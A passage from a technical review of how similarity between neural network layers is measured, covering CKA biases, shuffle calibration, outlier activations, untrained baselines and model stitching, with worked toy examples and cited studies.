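Usama and Chang give one untrained score per measure, not broken down by depth, so their baseline can't show at which depths training changes similarity. The trained average of 0.612 would result from averaging the scores for the two stages if about 56 per cent of the layers came before the decision point. If it arose this way, similarity before the decision point is 0.875, almost the same as between untrained models, and the whole reduction comes after that point.

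The low score after the decision point is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 for deep layers. Each model has its own decision point, so the comparison may have paired layers at different relative depths. The last few layers might also score very low and pull the average down.

Comparing trained models with untrained ones would be a more direct test. If the similarity between trained models is left over from before training, each should still resemble an untrained model. Usama and Chang compared trained models only with each other, and likewise untrained models, but there is some evidence from image networks on how the two kinds compare. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) notes that in Kornblith and colleagues' ten-layer network, CKA between the trained and untrained first layers was slightly above 0.8. In its own experiments, CKA could be nearly 1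 for networks that fitted their training data perfectly. So the first layer can keep much of its original arrangement of the inputs, as measured by CKA, even though training changes its filters considerably.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that networks trained on one task were more similar to untrained networks than to networks trained on a different task. Networks trained on the same task were much more similar to each other. Training can therefore make networks less or more similar, depending on whether their tasks match. Language models are all trained to predict the next token, so training alone doesn't explain the lower similarity that Usama and Chang found. Differences in training text and instruction tuning may contribute, although the effect of difficulty was stronger without instruction tuning.

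### Why untrained image networks gave the opposite result

In the audit by Kapoor and colleagues, untrained networks scored lower than trained ones on all three measures, and the relative difference was greatest in the deeper layers. The two studies used different networks, inputs and measures, each of which may contribute to their differing results.

One is how much weight the measure gives to the largest directions of variation. Suppose that in an untrained pair, the layers share one direction with a variance of 9, and each has ten smaller directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other's. In a trained pair, each layer has ten directions of equal variance, and seven of them match. With many inputs, the scores are:

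| Invented pair | CKA | Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Trained | 0.70 | 0.70 |

CKA ranks the untrained pair as more similar than the trained pair, and Procrustes does the reverse, because CKA squares the variances and so gives more weight to a dominant direction. Untrained networks could easily have such a direction, for example one that follows the overall contrast of an image or the length of a prompt.

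A brain study found a similar effect. Some earlier work had reported that untrained networks match scans of V1 better than trained ones do. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced this advantage to the overall strength of the response to each image, which in V1 follows the image's contrast. With one way of processing the scans, the untrained network was ahead by 0.116 in all eight people, but removing differences in response strength from both the network and the scans turned this into a deficit of 0.009. The advantage also appeared in only one of 28 ways of analysing that dataset. CKA removes one source of the problem by subtracting each neuron's mean, but a strong response to high-contrast images can remain.

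The choice of measure can't explain everything, however, since mutual k-NN also ranked the untrained language models higher. Procrustes also isn't always better than CKA at detecting training. In *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024), neither measure could properly distinguish recurrent networks with different amounts of training. A measure that compares how activity changes over time could distinguish them. Its distance from fully pretrained networks was 0.341 for partly pretrained networks and 0.600 for untrained ones.

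Width probably matters as well. The first convolutional layers in Kapoor and colleagues' networks have 64 channels, and the audit used only one number from each, so the random errors in similarity are large and carry over to later layers. The language models are far wider, which brings them closer to the case where all random networks share one kernel. Kapoor and colleagues also fitted each mapping on some images and scored it on others, so chance agreement couldn't raise their scores.

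The inputs also differ. An untrained language model can group problems by shared words and layout, but even photographs of the same kind of object rarely match pixel by pixel. Once an untrained image network loses the simple differences in colour and contrast, it has little left for grouping images consistently.

If these explanations are right, training affects the two kinds of profile differently. In image networks, similarity already declines with depth before training, and training makes the decline less steep in relative terms. In Usama and Chang's language models, the high similarity in early layers doesn't require training, but the late drop probably does, since nothing in the kernel argument implies that wide random networks would diverge abruptly at a model's decision point. Measuring similarity at every layer of untrained versions of the language models would test this.

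### Interpretable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders look for recognisable concepts instead of comparing whole layers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such features require a trained model. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each. One version used the model's weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights, including or excluding the token embeddings, with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

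Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored each feature in two steps. A language model wrote a description of the text that activates the feature. A model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest model the random versions scored lower.

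In a control experiment, the trained model received a new random embedding every time a token appeared. Scores fell to near chance. The random models' features therefore depend on consistent token identities, which the inputs supply without any training.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Text may already contain many concepts, with only a few present at a time, and a random network may preserve this structure. If an input x is a mixture Dz of a few active concepts z, a random layer with weights W turns it into WDz, which is still a mixture of the same few concepts. Alternatively, random networks may make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both in experiments with small random networks.

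Heap and colleagues found that features in trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, so later features responded to a range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, features at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few.

This affects the earlier finding by Lan and colleagues that sparse features in the middle layers of different models have similar arrangements. Their baseline of random pairings is a form of shuffling, so it can't remove similarity forced by the inputs, and features that respond to a single word easily pass their shared-keyword filter. Heap and colleagues didn't compare features between models, so the arrangements in trained models may still be much more alike than those in untrained ones. But if single-word features account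 for most of the matches, untrained models could show similar agreement, which should change little with depth because their features stay tied to particular tokens in every layer.

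## Whether the shape depends on the measure

Part of any similarity score comes from factors other than what two networks share, which can include the size of a layer or a few unusual inputs. If that part changes from layer to layer, the shape of the profile changes too.

### Chance similarity in wide layers

Linear CKA between two unrelated layers is above zero and rises with the number of neurons. Suppose each layer has d neurons, and all their activations on n inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), and each part has a simple average:

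- YᵀX has d² entries. Each is a sum of n products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages n. The numerator therefore averages nd².
- XᵀX has d diagonal entries, each a sum of n squares, and the square of such a sum averages n² + 2n. The other d(d − 1) entries have squares that average n. The total is nd(n + d + 1), and YᵀY has the same total.

Dividing the first result by the second gives, to a close approximation,

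chance CKA = d / (n + d + 1)

| Neurons in each layer | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 512 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

ResNet-50 has 64 channels after its first layer and 2,048 at the end. If researchers averaged each channel to one number and compared two such networks on 1,000 images, the measured similarity would rise with depth from 0.06 to 0.67, even if the networks' features were random and independent.

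The bias also inflates scores when the similarity is real. If b is the chance score and c is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give, the same calculation gives a measured score of about c + (1 − c)b for features of equal variance. A true CKA of 0.25 at both ends of the network would then appear as 0.30 at the start and 0.75 at the end. Gröger and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of inputs, the measured score approaches 1 as layers widen, even if the true score is low.

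Real layers deviate from the formula because their neurons are not independent. Many rise and fall together, so most of the variance lies along a few directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a layer's principal directions, its effective dimension is

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

D equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if one has nearly all the variance. If D is measured on the same n inputs, the average linear CKA over every possible shuffling is exactly √(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1). Layers X and Y both have D = 62² / 2,500 = 1.54, so their shuffled baseline is 1.54 / 3 = 0.51. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that D is usually far smaller than the number of neurons, so real chance scores are usually far below those in the table.

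The direction of the bias therefore depends on how D changes with depth and, in convolutional networks, on how researchers treat the grids. A common ResNet for CIFAR-10 has 16 channels on a 32-by-32 grid in its first stage and 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid in its last. Flattening these into one row per image gives D = 16,384 and D = 4,096. With 10,000 images, the formula for independent features then gives 0.62 and 0.29, a false fall with depth instead of a false rise.

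### Removing the bias

The bias comes from the diagonals of the similarity matrices K and L. A diagonal entry is an input's similarity to itself. It is always positive, so it adds to the numerator even after shuffling. The debiased version of CKA sets the diagonals to zero and then adjusts for the sums of the rows. With rᵢ and sᵢ as the row sums of the two matrices, it replaces ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ with

H(K, L) = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σrᵢ)(Σsᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σrᵢsᵢ / (n − 2)

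and the score is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). It averages about zero for unrelated layers and can be negative.

For layers X and Y, H(K, L) is 848 + 641 − 1,505, or about −16, and H(K, K) and H(L, L) are both about 33. The debiased score is −0.5, compared with 0.94 for ordinary CKA. In both layers, D is equally dissimilar to A, B and C, so it contributes nothing once its similarity to itself is excluded. The score then reflects only how A, B and C relate to each other, which differs between the two layers.

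Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that debiasing centered kernel alignment (CKA) changes how similarity varies with depth in real data. They compared the layers of two image networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at the same 720 images. Ordinary CKA with V1, an early visual area, rose through the layers of both networks, but it also rose after the researchers shuffled the images. Debiased CKA was zero after shuffling. With the correct pairing, it was small but positive, and it recovered a pattern known from earlier research, in which early visual areas match early layers and later areas match later ones. The calculation is the same for two artificial networks.

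Gröger and colleagues tested other measures on random data. The Procrustes score also rises with width, while RSA stays near zero. The average CCA correlation is highest when the number of neurons is close to the number of inputs, so a network that widens past that number could show a false peak in similarity partway through its layers.

Layer width doesn't affect the mutual k-NN score expected by chance. If two layers are unrelated, an input's k neighbours in the first are a random k of the remaining n − 1 inputs, so each of its neighbours in the second is among them with probability k / (n − 1), which is also the expected score. For the toy layers, this is 1/3 at k = 1, so their score of 0.25 is slightly below chance. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, it is about 0.01.

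Width could therefore explain a rise in ordinary CKA in later layers when layers widen with depth and inputs are few. It may also have contributed to Kornblith and colleagues' finding that the CKA between copies of a network approaches 1 as the copies widen. It can't explain the decline that Mehrer and colleagues measured with RSA, or the flat best-match curves that Wolfram and Schein found with mutual k-NN. It also can't explain the high similarity among Pythia models in early layers, because Brown and colleagues used a debiased estimator. Most language models have the same width at every layer, so only a change in effective dimension could make their chance score vary with depth.

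### Choosing the best of many layer pairs

The highest score in a layer-pair matrix tends to be inflated by chance. Two 2-layer networks have 4 layer pairs, and two 128-layer networks have 16,384. If the scores of unrelated layers varied independently around a common average, the highest of 4 would typically be about one standard deviation above it and the highest of 16,384 about four. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of artificial models made of independent random numbers, whose highest CKA rose as layers were added.

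Their remedy for both problems is to calibrate each score against shuffled data. For a single pair of layers, they shuffle the inputs of one layer 200 times and recompute the score each time. They then sort the 201 scores, including the real one, and take the 191st smallest as the threshold τ, which unrelated layers exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

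or zero if the score is below τ. Perfect similarity stays at 1. If τ is 0.68, a raw score of 0.75 becomes 0.22.

For a maximum over many pairs of layers, the method applies the same shuffle to every layer of one network, recomputes the whole matrix and keeps its highest value. Repeating this shows how high the maximum gets by chance. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work, because taking the maximum still favours pairs that scored high by chance.

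How much selection matters depends on the measure. Wolfram and Schein took the best match for each layer from up to 80 candidates. An unrelated layer would score about 0.005 by chance on their measure, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 if the texts are roughly independent, so the best of 80 would score only about 0.006, which is far too low to produce their flat curves. Every layer of a model also has the same number of candidates, so selection tends to raise the whole curve without tilting it. But it can hide a difference in where similar layers are, as it did for the invented networks P and Q.

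### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues used their method to test the claim by Huh and colleagues that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images and kept the highest-scoring pair of layers for each pair of models. The table shows how strongly the similarity scores correlated with the language models' ability.

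| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes score | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend remains under the measure of local neighbourhoods but weakens or disappears under the global measures. Comparisons of video and language models gave a similar result. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how the inputs are arranged overall.

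The evidence against global convergence is less consistent than the evidence for local convergence. Ordinary and debiased CKA should give about the same answer after calibration, but one keeps a correlation of 0.45 and the other has none. All 204 pairs remained above chance on both kinds of measure. These models are therefore globally similar, but it is unclear whether that similarity grows.

They also argue that the exact distances between neighbours differ from model to model. When they used a form of CKA in which similarity fades quickly with distance, calibration reduced the scores almost to zero. But the raw scores had been close to 1 because, at that setting, nearly every input resembles only itself. The measure could therefore detect little agreement even if it existed, so this is weak evidence that local distances differ.

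Calibration with shuffled data removes only chance agreement, not similarity forced by the inputs. The comparison reports only the best pair of layers for each pair of models, so it doesn't show how the correction would change the curve of similarity over depth. The formulas suggest that the change would be largest for CKA on wide layers with high effective dimension, and barely visible for mutual k-NN.

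### A few images that dominate late layers

Debiased CKA can still depend heavily on a small group of inputs. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) used it to compare ResNets of many widths and depths. In small networks, corresponding layers were similar across random seeds. Very wide or very deep networks contained a long block of mostly later layers that were nearly identical to one another within a network but very different between seeds. In those networks, similarity between seeds would therefore start fairly high and drop at the block.

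The blocks appear when a network is large for its training set. When the researchers cut the amount of training data, narrower networks developed them too. Inside a block, a single direction carries most of the variance, and CKA then measures little else. If layer X has variances λᵢ along its principal directions and layer Y has variances μⱼ, ordinary linear CKA is

Σλᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²)

where cᵢⱼ is the correlation, over the inputs, between direction i of X and direction j of Y. Suppose two layers share ten directions of variance 1 perfectly, and each also has one private direction of variance 90. CKA is 10 / 8,110, or about 0.001. Without the private directions it would be 1.

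Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that the dominant direction responds to a small group of images that produce far larger activations than the rest. These images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in a copy trained from another seed. Leaving out the 10 per cent of test images that contributed most to the direction removed the block in all three copies examined, and in one copy 1 per cent was enough.

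The researchers also trained networks with a penalty on any layer whose first principal component carried more than 20 per cent of the variance. The penalty removed the blocks without reducing accuracy, and separately trained copies became more similar. So part of the drop in similarity between such networks in late layers comes from an arbitrary sensitivity to a particular background colour. This sensitivity is a real difference between the networks, but we can infer little from it about how they process most images.

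This can explain sharp late drops in networks that are large relative to their data. It does not explain the decline in Mehrer and colleagues' nine-layer networks, since small networks generally lack blocks. Kapoor and colleagues also found nearly the same decline when they used rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme activations.

The blocks also complicate Kornblith and colleagues' finding that wider copies are more alike. In Nguyen and colleagues' widest networks, the late layers differed between copies. These networks were deeper than Kornblith and colleagues' and had a different design, so width alone probably doesn't determine how similar two copies become.

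### Changing CKA without changing the answers

Davari and colleagues prove how far a few inputs can move ordinary CKA. Take an exact copy of layer X and move input A further and further away, leaving the other inputs where they are. CKA between X and its copy starts at 1 and approaches

(n / (n − 1)) × K_AA / ‖K‖

which is 4/3 × 8/50, or 0.21. With 10,000 inputs of similar size and an effective dimension of 25, moving one input would eventually lower CKA to about 0.0005.

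The result also holds when a whole group of inputs is shifted. In the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the researchers moved the representations of a set of images in a direction that did not cross any boundary between categories. CKA with the original layer fell to almost zero, although the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90 per cent accuracy.

They then retrained a network to produce CKA scores of their choosing while keeping its outputs the same. They compared its layers with one another, not with another network's:

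| Target for CKA between the network's own layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (original network) | 85.9% |
| first and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| all layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| all layers as different as possible | 85.4% |

Researchers were able to make the table of similarity scores resemble a Christmas tree. The network with uniformly similar layers had moved some images of one category far from the rest, much as in the proof.

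These experiments show that a CKA profile can change greatly while accuracy hardly changes, and that a low score may reflect a shift in a few inputs. They don't suggest that published profiles are arbitrary, because ordinary training doesn't optimize for a particular CKA.

High scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. CKA was fairly high in the early layers in both comparisons, but the filters looked very different. A high CKA score in the early layers is therefore poor evidence that two networks have learned the same filters.

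Switching to another measure doesn't guarantee a better answer. Klabunde and colleagues describe a benchmark that checked more than 20 measures against differences in networks' accuracy and predictions, and none was consistently best.

### Very large activations in language models

In language models, individual tokens can dominate in the same way. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds extremely large activations in a few fixed neurons, mostly at the start of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. These activations arise in the early layers, persist through the middle and fade near the end. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces them to the first layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. It also reports large values in the last two layers.

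The size of outlier activations varies between models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Where the middle layers had very large activations, one or two directions carried 50 to 90 per cent of the variance. In models whose activations increased gradually, that much variance was spread over hundreds of directions. Changing a model's design may not remove the outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with a separate channel reserved for their answers, and the outliers reappeared there.

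The effect on a profile depends on which tokens researchers keep. Suppose they compare all 1,024 tokens of a passage, and in both models the first token has an activation vector of length 1,000 while the others have length 10. The first token supplies about 90 per cent of the variance, so ordinary CKA would be about 0.99 even if the models had nothing else in common. Debiased CKA would largely exclude a lone outlier, as it excluded D. But if several full stops in the passage also had large activations, the products between them would remain in the calculation. This could have contributed to the blocks of similar layers that Brown and colleagues found in Pythia.

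Averaging over tokens creates a different problem. In a model that processes text from left to right, the first token's activations don't depend on any other token, so they are the same in every text that opens with the same marker. An activation of 8,000 there adds 400 to the average of a 20-token text and 200 to that of a 40-token text. Two models could then appear similar mainly because both sets of averages reflect text length. If researchers keep only the last token, the texts may fall into the same two groups in both models, those that end in a full stop and those that don't.

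Since the outliers last from the early layers to the middle and then fade, they could produce a high plateau followed by a late drop. That resembles the profile Usama and Chang found with CKA, though nobody has tested whether outliers caused it. Recomputing the scores without the affected neurons would be a simple test. Mutual k-NN only partly avoids this problem, because a neuron with very large and varying activations can also determine which texts are neighbours.

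Outliers are unlikely to explain the mid-depth peak in similarity that Acevedo and colleagues found between translations, because their averages left out the start of each sentence and its final punctuation.

The last layer has a different kind of outlier. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds neurons there with extreme values for most inputs, and shows that many models use them to favour frequent words. If two models do this for the same texts, it should make them more similar at the output, so these neurons are more likely to cause a small final rise in similarity than a drop.

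### Tokens, inputs and positions inside a layer

The choice of tokens also changes the number of rows in the comparison. With 100 passages and only the last token of each, two unrelated layers of 4,096 independent neurons would have a CKA of 0.98. With all 1,024 tokens of each passage, or 102,400 rows, the same layers would have a CKA of 0.04.

However, tokens from one passage are not independent, so the second figure is too optimistic. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, such as shuffling within groups or moving whole groups. Unrestricted shuffles may make the chance score too low, so two models could appear related only because both keep each passage's tokens together.

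Using every token also raises the similarity scores of the early layers, as it probably did in Wu and colleagues' comparison. But token choice can't explain the diagonals Wolfram and Schein found, since they used the same token position at every depth.

Comparing only the last token's representations can miss agreement in the middle layers, as Acevedo and colleagues found with translations. A similarity curve that is flat for the last token may therefore have a peak when representations are averaged over tokens.

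The choice of inputs matters most for measures that depend on fine detail. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that linear CKA between image models is stable with 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours still varies slightly more with 30,000. Nguyen and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 kept their blocks of similar layers when given slightly corrupted images or images from CIFAR-100, but showed very different patterns when given medical images.

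Separate profiles can be computed for the same networks on different kinds of input. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) compares copies of small language models on sequences from a complete artificial grammar, and separately on sequences from one part of it. It also cautions that a high CKA doesn't show which features the copies share.

Researchers must also decide where inside a layer to measure. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) records activations at 11 points in every transformer layer. In their 2020 comparison of ResNets, Nguyen and colleagues found that the sums after skip connections resembled one another more than they resembled activations inside the blocks. A similarity profile that mixes such positions will zigzag, as it did for Yamins and Nayebi's AlexNet-like networks. Recording only one point per layer removes the zigzag, but not a decline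 that runs through the whole network.

Comparing layers at the same relative depth can make measured similarity decline if the most similar layers are at increasingly different relative depths in the two networks. This is a particular risk for language models from different families, such as OPT and the other models in Cheng and colleagues' study. The decline between image networks of identical design is harder to explain this way, because their most similar layers are usually at the same depth.

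## Whether similar layers do the same job

A similarity score compares the activations of two layers but doesn't measure how the rest of each network uses them. Later layers may be unaffected by a large difference between two representations, or depend on a small one that hardly changes the score. A more direct test of whether two layers do the same job is to replace one with the other and check whether the network still works.

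### Joining two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced this test, now called model stitching, in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. It combines the early layers of one network, the sender, with the late layers of another, the receiver.

1. Train both networks as usual, then freeze their weights.
2. Cut both at the chosen depth, keeping the sender's layers before the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
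3. Insert a small map between the two halves and train only this map, usually on the receiver's task.
4. Measure the combined network's error on new inputs and subtract the receiver's original error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

Without the map, joining halves of even equivalent networks would fail, because their neurons are in a different order. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined two halves directly, the error on ImageNet was above 99 per cent. In convolutional networks, the map usually computes each channel the second network receives as a weighted sum of the first network's channels at the same position, so it can't move information between positions.

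A map that is too powerful could compute what the sender was supposed to provide. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* checked for this by using an untrained sender. The penalty was high in the later layers, so the map wasn't making up for the missing training there. But it was low in the first few layers, so a successful stitch near the input doesn't show that the sender has learned anything.

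### Losses at different depths

Lenc and Vedaldi's receiver was an AlexNet with an error of 43 per cent on ImageNet. The senders were similar networks trained on ImageNet, on Places (a collection of scene photographs), or on a mixture of the two. The table gives each combination's error on ImageNet.

| Cut after | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
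| conv2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| conv3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| conv4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| conv5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The penalty rises with depth in all three columns, but it rises much more when the sender was trained only on scenes. This fits the view that early features are general and later ones depend on the task.

Later work found that the accuracy lost by joining two networks trained in the same way barely rose with depth. *Revisiting Model Stitching* joined pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed, including ResNets of several sizes, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. The loss was at most about 3 percentage points at any depth. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results. Deep layers that are less similar by most measures can therefore still be nearly interchangeable.

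Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found the largest loss of accuracy near the input. In a 20-layer ResNet, stitching after the first convolution kept only 80 per cent of the receiver's accuracy, while stitching at most later points kept nearly all of it. One possible reason is that the first convolution reduces each patch of 27 numbers to 16 channels. Two copies may discard different parts of the patch, and no later map can recover what the sender discarded.

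Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched a network trained on ImageNet into one trained to recognise 40 attributes of celebrity faces. The combined network kept 99.8 per cent of the face network's accuracy at the earliest cut and 97.0 per cent at the last. Always guessing the more common answer would keep 87.6 per cent, so stitching lost about 2 per cent of the face network's advantage over guessing at the earliest cut and about 24 per cent at the last. The loss was close to zero at every depth when they stitched two face networks together.

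Changing the labels also mainly affects the later layers. *Revisiting Model Stitching* trained senders on CIFAR-10 images labelled only as animals or objects, or with some or all labels replaced at random. The first half of these networks worked as well in a normal receiver as the receiver's own layers did, unless all the labels were random.

### Interchangeable layers with low CKA

Grigg and colleagues found that CKA between supervised and SimCLR networks fell rapidly in the last blocks. *Revisiting Model Stitching* compared the same two kinds of training on CIFAR-10. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but stitching the networks together lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, the early layers of networks trained by three label-free methods could also be stitched to the later layers of a supervised network at every depth, with accuracy falling by up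 to 5 points. The differences that lower CKA here seem to matter little for classification.

CKA can't show which of two layers is more useful, because its similarity score is the same in either order. Between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, the score fell as low as 0 in some layers. Yet stitching layers trained on 25,000 images into a network trained on 10,000 improved that network's accuracy. Layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but layers from the narrower network didn't improve the wider one.

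Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself using a map that initially left the activations unchanged, so CKA started at 1. They then trained the map to lower CKA while preserving performance, and CKA dropped below 0.7 while accuracy hardly changed. In ordinary stitching, CKA between the mapped activations and the receiving network's own also often fell as the map improved, because training rewarded activations that the receiving network could use, even if they didn't match its own exactly.

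### Two linear networks that compute the same sum

Two small networks show why this is possible. Each takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs their sum. Network A has hidden activations 3x₁ and x₂, and it adds a third of the first activation to the second. Network B has hidden activations x₁ and 3x₂, and it adds the first activation to a third of the second.

| Input | Hidden layer of A | Hidden layer of B | Output of both |
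|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 1 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −3) | −1 |

Networks A and B always produce the same output, but the CKA between their hidden layers is only 18/82, or 0.22. Dividing A's first activation by 3 and multiplying its second by 3 gives B's hidden layer, so the stitching penalty is zero.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses this freedom for all linear networks with one hidden layer. If W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, the network computes W₂W₁x for an input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden layer but not the output, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. The paper's full solution also covers inputs with parts that the task doesn't need. It allows almost any arrangement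 of the inputs' hidden representations, and in one example they form the outline of an elephant.

Conversely, two networks can have the same hidden layer but compute different functions. If A's output were a third of the first activation minus the second, the network would compute x₁ − x₂. Its hidden layer would be unchanged, so its CKA with the original would still be 1.

Braun and colleagues then ask why real networks often have similar representations if their function doesn't require it. They prove that neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs narrows the choice enough. Resistance to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is proportional to

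(sum of squared hidden activations) + (sum of squared output weights)

plus a constant. For A, this is 20 + 1.1 = 21.1 over the four inputs, and it is the same for B. The lowest possible value is 4, from a network C whose hidden layer contains only 0.71(x₁ + x₂), which it multiplies by 1.41 to get the output. Any other network that reaches this minimum has the same hidden arrangement apart from rotation or reflection, so CKA between two such networks is 1.

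C discards x₁ − x₂, so no linear map can recover A's hidden layer from C's. But C can still be the sender for A, because A's output layer uses only the sum. Predicting one layer from another is therefore a stricter test than stitching. In simulations, Braun and colleagues found that how well one network's hidden layer predicted another's depended more on whether each kept such unneeded information than on whether they computed the same function.

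The proof covers only linear networks, but some changes to a ReLU network's hidden representations also leave its predictions unchanged. Braun and colleagues altered a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits until its hidden representations of 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same. They could also change the hidden layer without changing the output at all, for example by adding neurons that have no effect on the next layer, but Yamins and Nayebi's theorems exclude such neurons by assumption. These constructions show that such networks are possible, but not that training usually produces them. Common methods that keep weights small may favour solutions like C, in which similar representations are better evidence of similar function.

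### High similarity with important information missing

CKA can also stay high when a layer has lost something the network needs. Shuffling the positions in a convolutional layer's grids, the same way for every image, leaves CKA unchanged because it only reorders neurons. But the shuffle destroys the spatial pattern that the next filters use, and a map that works on one position at a time can't restore it.

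In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) prove that similarity still puts an upper limit on the extra error after stitching, if the receiver's later layers can magnify small differences only by a limited factor. They measure similarity with kernel alignment, which is CKA without the centring step. The limit is less useful when the later layers can magnify differences by a large factor, because then even a small mismatch can change the answer. The result also doesn't imply that stitching fails when alignment is low, as networks A and B illustrate.

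Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much information a layer can lose before different similarity measures detect the change. They took the last layer of BERT, which has 768 neurons, and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. They then trained a probe on what remained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a change as detected once the distance between the altered and original layers exceeded the distance between the last layers of two BERT models trained from different seeds.

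| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None (complete layer) | 0% | 80% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA detected the loss. This happens because CKA squares the variances. Suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 10 and twenty with a variance of 1. Deleting all twenty lowers CKA with the original only to 0.91, but lowers the Procrustes score to 0.58.

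Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a layer's activity, has the opposite weakness. By this measure, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. Yet probe accuracy changes a lot with depth and only a little with the random seed. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers three positions away in the first model, and Procrustes could at four or five positions.

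Ding and colleagues turned these checks into a larger benchmark. They chose the representation with the best probe accuracy as a reference, then tested whether representations further from it also differed more in accuracy. CKA and CCA did poorly in the tests involving depth and deleted components, while Procrustes did consistently well. Other tests used accuracy on data unlike the training set, and in one of them no measure did significantly better than chance. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites a study by Hayne, Jung and Carter that also found that such measures often fail tests of function.

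### Stitches that succeed for the wrong reason

Stitching can also make different networks look alike. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that networks with very different internal representations don't always fail the stitching test, although *Revisiting Model Stitching* argues that they would.

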